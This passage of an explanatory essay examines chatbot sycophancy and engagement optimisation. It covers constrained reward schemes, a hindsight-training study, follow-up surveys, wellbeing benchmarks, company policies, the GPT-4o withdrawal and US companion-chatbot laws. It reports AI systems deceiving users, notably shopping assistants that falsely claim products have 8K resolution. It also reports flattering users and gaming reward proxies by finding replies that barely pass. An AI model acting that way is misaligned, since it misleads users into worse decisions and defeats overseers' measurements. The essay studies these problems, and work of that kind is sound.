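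A company that monitors user approval without training on it loses information it could have trained on. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a paid rater who doesn't know what the user needed may miss the fault. It is also hard to keep monitoring from influencing which version the company releases. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update largely because test users liked it, so the company has to be willing to reject a popular version.

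A company that still wants to train on reactions could count them only for replies that are helpful enough, as Han and colleagues proposed, instead of using a weighted sum of liking and helpfulness. The invented scores below show how the two methods can differ when the woman asks what the chatbot thinks of her business plan.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted liking | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
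| Calls the plan brilliant | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Praises the idea and points out the missing tax | 7 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Lists the errors and nothing else | 8 | 2 | 5.0 |

An equally weighted sum favours the flattering reply. If the company instead requires a helpfulness score of at least 6 and picks the best-liked reply that meets it, the second reply is chosen.

The company could also get the second reply by weighting helpfulness at 0.6 and liking at 0.4, which makes the totals 5.8, 6.2 and 5.6. But if she is so excited by one in the morning that the flattering reply's predicted liking rises from 10 to 12, its total becomes 6.6, the highest again. Liking may be highest in intense conversations, and in a weighted sum, enough of it can make up for any lack of helpfulness, whereas the minimum still rules out the flattering reply.

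This works only if the minimum applies to every reply. If the company merely requires average helpfulness $H$ to be at least $c$ while it maximises average liking $L$, training can solve the problem by maximising the average of

$$L + \lambda (H - c)$$

This is another weighted sum, in which training raises the weight $\lambda$ until average helpfulness is high enough. A spreadsheet answer that scores 9 for helpfulness could then offset a flattering answer that scores 3.

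Setting the minimum is also harder than the example suggests. Reward model scores are only relative, so a score of 6 may be easy to reach on one prompt and almost impossible on another. It would be safer to require each reply to be at least as helpful as the current model's answer to the same prompt, although a bad reply would still pass if the current model's answer was no better.

No live test shows whether the constraint would have stopped the farewells. There is some reason for optimism, because Han and colleagues applied the heart, helpfulness and safety rewards to separate sets of prompts, so a farewell that earned a high heart score may never have received a helpfulness score. They also found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so a constraint might reduce hearts only slightly in ordinary conversations. But a helpfulness score is a proxy too, and training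 would tend to find the best-liked replies that barely pass, as it did with the AI judges in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Meta's ceiling on win rates limits optimisation pressure directly, but it restricts good gains as well as bad ones.

### Asking after the consequences are known

People may judge advice better once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built this into training. They reason that someone who rates a chatbot straight after a conversation is partly rating a prediction of how things will go, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback measure

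$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $U(s)$ is how well the user's choice turns out if the facts are $s$. The first average uses the user's beliefs after the conversation, $b$, and the second uses a separate estimate of the facts, $P$, that the conversation can't affect.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but no set in the shop has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot lies and she becomes 90 per cent sure that a set has 8K, her expected value from buying it is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so lying scores higher than telling the truth, which scores 0. Once she has the television at home, the lie scores −1.

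Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played the customer, who could choose one of three products or none, and another simulation step revealed what the customer had bought. The larger model then compared two conversations and picked the better one, either before or after learning the outcome. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons. When the judgments came before the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant trained this way falsely told a customer that two products had 8K, while the one trained on judgments made after the outcome correctly said that none did.

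The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Ratings are out of 5. A purchase that fails the requirement has a value of −1. The value of any other purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
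| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were practically equal, so an A/B test judged on them would have found nothing wrong with the first assistant. The study is therefore some of the best evidence that the timing of a question can matter more than its wording. But the case was easy, because the researchers gave people a single requirement, the chatbot's replies were written in advance, and participants learned within minutes whether the product met the requirement. A program that checked the assistant's claims against the product list would have caught the same lies.

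The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. On a standard set of tests, the score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training with hindsight, and 0.43 after training with immediate judgments. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and 0.700 with immediate judgments.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be accurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving the user if its words can't affect the simulation. That removes a motive for deception, but the simulator can still be biased. If it wrongly predicts that nearly every new business fails, the chatbot will learn to discourage nearly everyone from starting one.

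Hindsight also works only for consequences that people learn about. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information, even if a suitable product had been available. A chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have escaped blame, much like the simulated booking assistant that talked travellers out of their trips. The woman with the business plan would learn a lot if she resigned and failed, but if the chatbot persuaded her to stay, she would never find out how the business would have done.

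#### Following up with real users

Instead of using simulation, a company could survey real users weeks later. Anderson and colleagues recommend voluntary follow-ups, first for evaluation and then, if they prove valid, for training. These surveys have three main problems.

Dropout can bias a survey of outcomes if people who were harmed are less likely to answer than people who were helped. Suppose a chatbot's advice helped 600 people and harmed 400, and that 10 per cent of those helped answer the survey but only 4 per cent of those harmed. The company receives 60 good reports and 16 bad ones, and concludes that the advice helped 79 per cent of people when the true figure is 60 per cent. Paying a small random sample to answer would reduce this bias.

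It is harder to attribute follow-up answers to particular replies. Someone who exchanges 300 messages with a chatbot in a month gives one answer about how the month went, and that answer also depends on their job, health and family. If changing a single reply shifted wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If changing the whole model shifted wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, the comparison would need about 6,300 per group. Follow-ups are therefore much better for comparing versions of a model than for scoring individual replies.

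Delayed feedback can also be out of date. One of Meta's reward models could no longer predict annotators' choices in live chats after about three months, so feedback on a decision made six months ago may concern a chatbot that has since been replaced.

Anderson and colleagues describe cheaper substitutes. The cheapest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. If a user keeps asking whether a date who has gone quiet is still interested, replying "They're probably just busy" is harmless once, but weeks of such reassurance may lead the user to put off looking honestly at the relationship. A more expensive substitute is a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts how it will end.

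Such predictions can become a reward in a way that avoids one trap. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* showed that a system rewarded for an intermediate step may stay there forever. Potential-based shaping, which Anderson and colleagues mention, instead rewards the change in a progress score $\Phi$ from one step to the next:

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If the woman's score rises by 2 when she feels inspired, it falls by 2 when the inspiration fades by morning, so a chatbot that inspires her every evening gains no net reward from the cycle. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the method only helps spread a long-term goal over many steps, and somebody still has to choose the goal.

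### Scoring chatbots for wellbeing

Benchmarks are faster because they need no users. The *Flourishing AI Benchmark*, which the technology company Gloo released in 2025, contains 1,229 questions on the areas of life in VanderWeele's account of flourishing, plus faith and spirituality. None of the 28 models in the first round scored above 72 out of 100. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a high score in one area does less to offset a low score in another. For example, scores of 8 and 2 have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of 4. A benchmark can easily build in a contested view of the good life. This one includes faith, which many people would not count as part of a good life.

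Anderson and colleagues want tests that distinguish emotional support from agreement and use conversations long enough to reveal growing dependence on the chatbot. They would rerun the same scenarios after each update and check whether some groups of users get more agreement than others.

OpenAI already tests for emotional reliance, which it describes as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports three checks on an update to GPT-5 and announces that the emotional reliance test is becoming part of the company's standard safety testing.

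| Check on emotional reliance | Older model | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from live conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' judgments of 507 difficult cases | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

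All three checks found an improvement, so the model probably does behave better by OpenAI's standards, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The automated grader recorded a fall in unacceptable replies from 50 to 3 per cent, while the clinicians found a much smaller improvement over a different older model. Across this and OpenAI's other mental health tests, clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That is too little agreement to justify the precision of an automated score of 97 per cent.

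None of these results shows that a higher-scoring chatbot leaves its users better off, and other research gives reason to doubt that the link is strong. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but their wellbeing did not improve. Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial of warm and cold versions of the same chatbot. The two versions would probably have scored quite differently on a test of manner, but their users' emotional health ended up the same.

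A company could check whether benchmark scores predict users' wellbeing some months later by comparing the scores of ten model versions with live test results, as Han and colleagues did for their heart predictor. To detect a difference of 0.05 SD between any two versions, it would need about 63,000 survey answers across all ten, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Until someone does this, benchmarks are useful for catching bad replies but make a poor training target.

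### What companies have committed to

Written policies can restrict what a company optimises, if it follows them. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) set out the aim of helping people do what they came for and then "get back to [their] life". OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, goes further and includes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic published a comparable document, Claude's constitution, in January 2026.

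| Document | Engagement | Reliance and personal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement, August 2025 | Puts finishing the task above time spent or clicks, but also tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns | ChatGPT should help people think through a big decision without making it for them |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, as described in March 2026 | Rules out optimising for revenue or for time that doesn't benefit the user | ChatGPT should avoid sycophancy by default |
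| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Another value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also warns against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants.

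OpenAI says the model should raise what the user might regret, such as sending an angry email, then leave the decision to them. With the woman at one in the morning, the chatbot would mention her savings and suggest waiting, but it wouldn't act as if she had already changed her mind just because it thinks she might later regret her decision. This is a sensible answer to the charge of paternalism. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. He also wishes OpenAI had kept the instruction to love humanity, which he thinks was more than a matter of style.

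The commitments are also vague where money is involved. A company that wants more use can usually find some benefit in it, so the term "non-beneficial" rules out little unless somebody measures the benefit. OpenAI's attention to return visits has the same weakness. Its "Code Orange" push for more daily users came only two months after the statement.

The companies' policies are better documented than their practices. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback, but didn't explain how. It also introduced pop-ups that ask users in long sessions whether it's a good time for a break, but the announcement gives no figures on how many users stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. OpenAI had earlier explained that the Spec usually describes behaviour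 up to three months ahead of current models, and that training can accidentally teach the wrong lesson. In its own tests, newer models comply better with the Spec, although it notes that testing older models against newer rules slightly exaggerates the improvement.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues published the best check available for Anthropic. They found that a company preference model neither favoured nor penalised disempowering replies. This falls short of Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude is meant to look after users' long-term interests.

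Outsiders could judge these promises more easily if companies published the weight they give to user reactions, or at least what they reward. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies disclose whether each chatbot mode is optimised for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They would let users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. They argue that these settings are not enough without changes to training, because training a model to please will keep counteracting them. Some critics disagree and think training can stay as it is. The people most captivated by a flattering chatbot may also be the least likely to switch to a coach.

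### The protests over GPT-4o

People who love a chatbot also lose something when a company changes it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three days after its statement about not trying to hold people's attention. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some wrote about the old one as if a friend had died. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Anderson and colleagues observe that users had also complained earlier, when ChatGPT was too affirming.

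In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It acknowledged that some people preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, but said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, because it was available only to paying users, who had to select it manually. Even 0.1 per cent could mean several hundred thousand people on a service with 800 million weekly users. Thousands signed petitions to keep the model.

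Their distress is a harm under any theory on which suffering or frustrated desires make a life worse. But neither the distress nor the protests show whether GPT-4o had been good or bad for them. People can grieve for a harmful relationship, and among the logs of delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied, most of those with a known model came from GPT-4o. However, some users wanted a writing partner whose style they knew, and a person who had found real comfort in the chatbot would also be upset to lose it.

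A company can make the withdrawal of a model less disruptive for users by giving them more notice. GPT-4o was first withdrawn without warning, and the second time with about two weeks' notice. A longer transition would give people time to finish a project or find company elsewhere. A company may also be able to keep a model's warmth while removing its flattery. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval changed how people judged their own behaviour, while a friendly tone made no significant difference. It is unclear how many of GPT-4o's admirers would accept a warm model that flattered them less, since some may have valued the agreement most.

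Companies that want to avoid such protests have a reason to act early. The longer people use a chatbot that encourages attachment, the more it hurts them when the company corrects the fault, and the more paying customers the company upsets.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have laws written for chatbots that form relationships with users. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026.

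| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it isn't human | At the start, and every three hours in a continuing conversation | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled, and always for users known to be minors |
| Reminders to take a break | None required | Every three hours for users known to be minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | The company must have a protocol for responding | The company must have a protocol and publish it |
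| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

California also requires companies to take measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Neither law restricts what a company may reward in training, though earlier drafts of California's bill came close. They would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote.

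The remaining duties would do little for the woman with the business plan. She has been talking for two hours, and break reminders start at three. In California they wouldn't apply to her anyway because she is an adult. She also already knows that she is talking to a machine. In the quarrel experiments, an approving reply had much the same effect on people whether they believed it came from an AI or a human, which suggests that notices telling users they are talking to an AI won't make them more sceptical of flattery. The crisis protocols probably matter more, because they apply when the danger is greatest.

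Other critics think the laws already go too far. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include general assistants that few people use for company. Compulsory notices raise free-speech questions, and the threat of lawsuits could lead companies to cut off emotional conversations that help people. Limiting duties to users known to be minors avoids making everyone prove their age, but gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors.

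A ban on optimising for engagement would apply to training itself but be hard to enforce. Better answers also bring people back, so a regulator with only usage figures couldn't tell a company that broke the rule from one that had improved its product. The platform in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues faces the same problem. It would be easier to require large companies to measure wellbeing in the A/B tests they already run and to publish the results alongside those for engagement, though the surveys would cost money and ask users for sensitive information.
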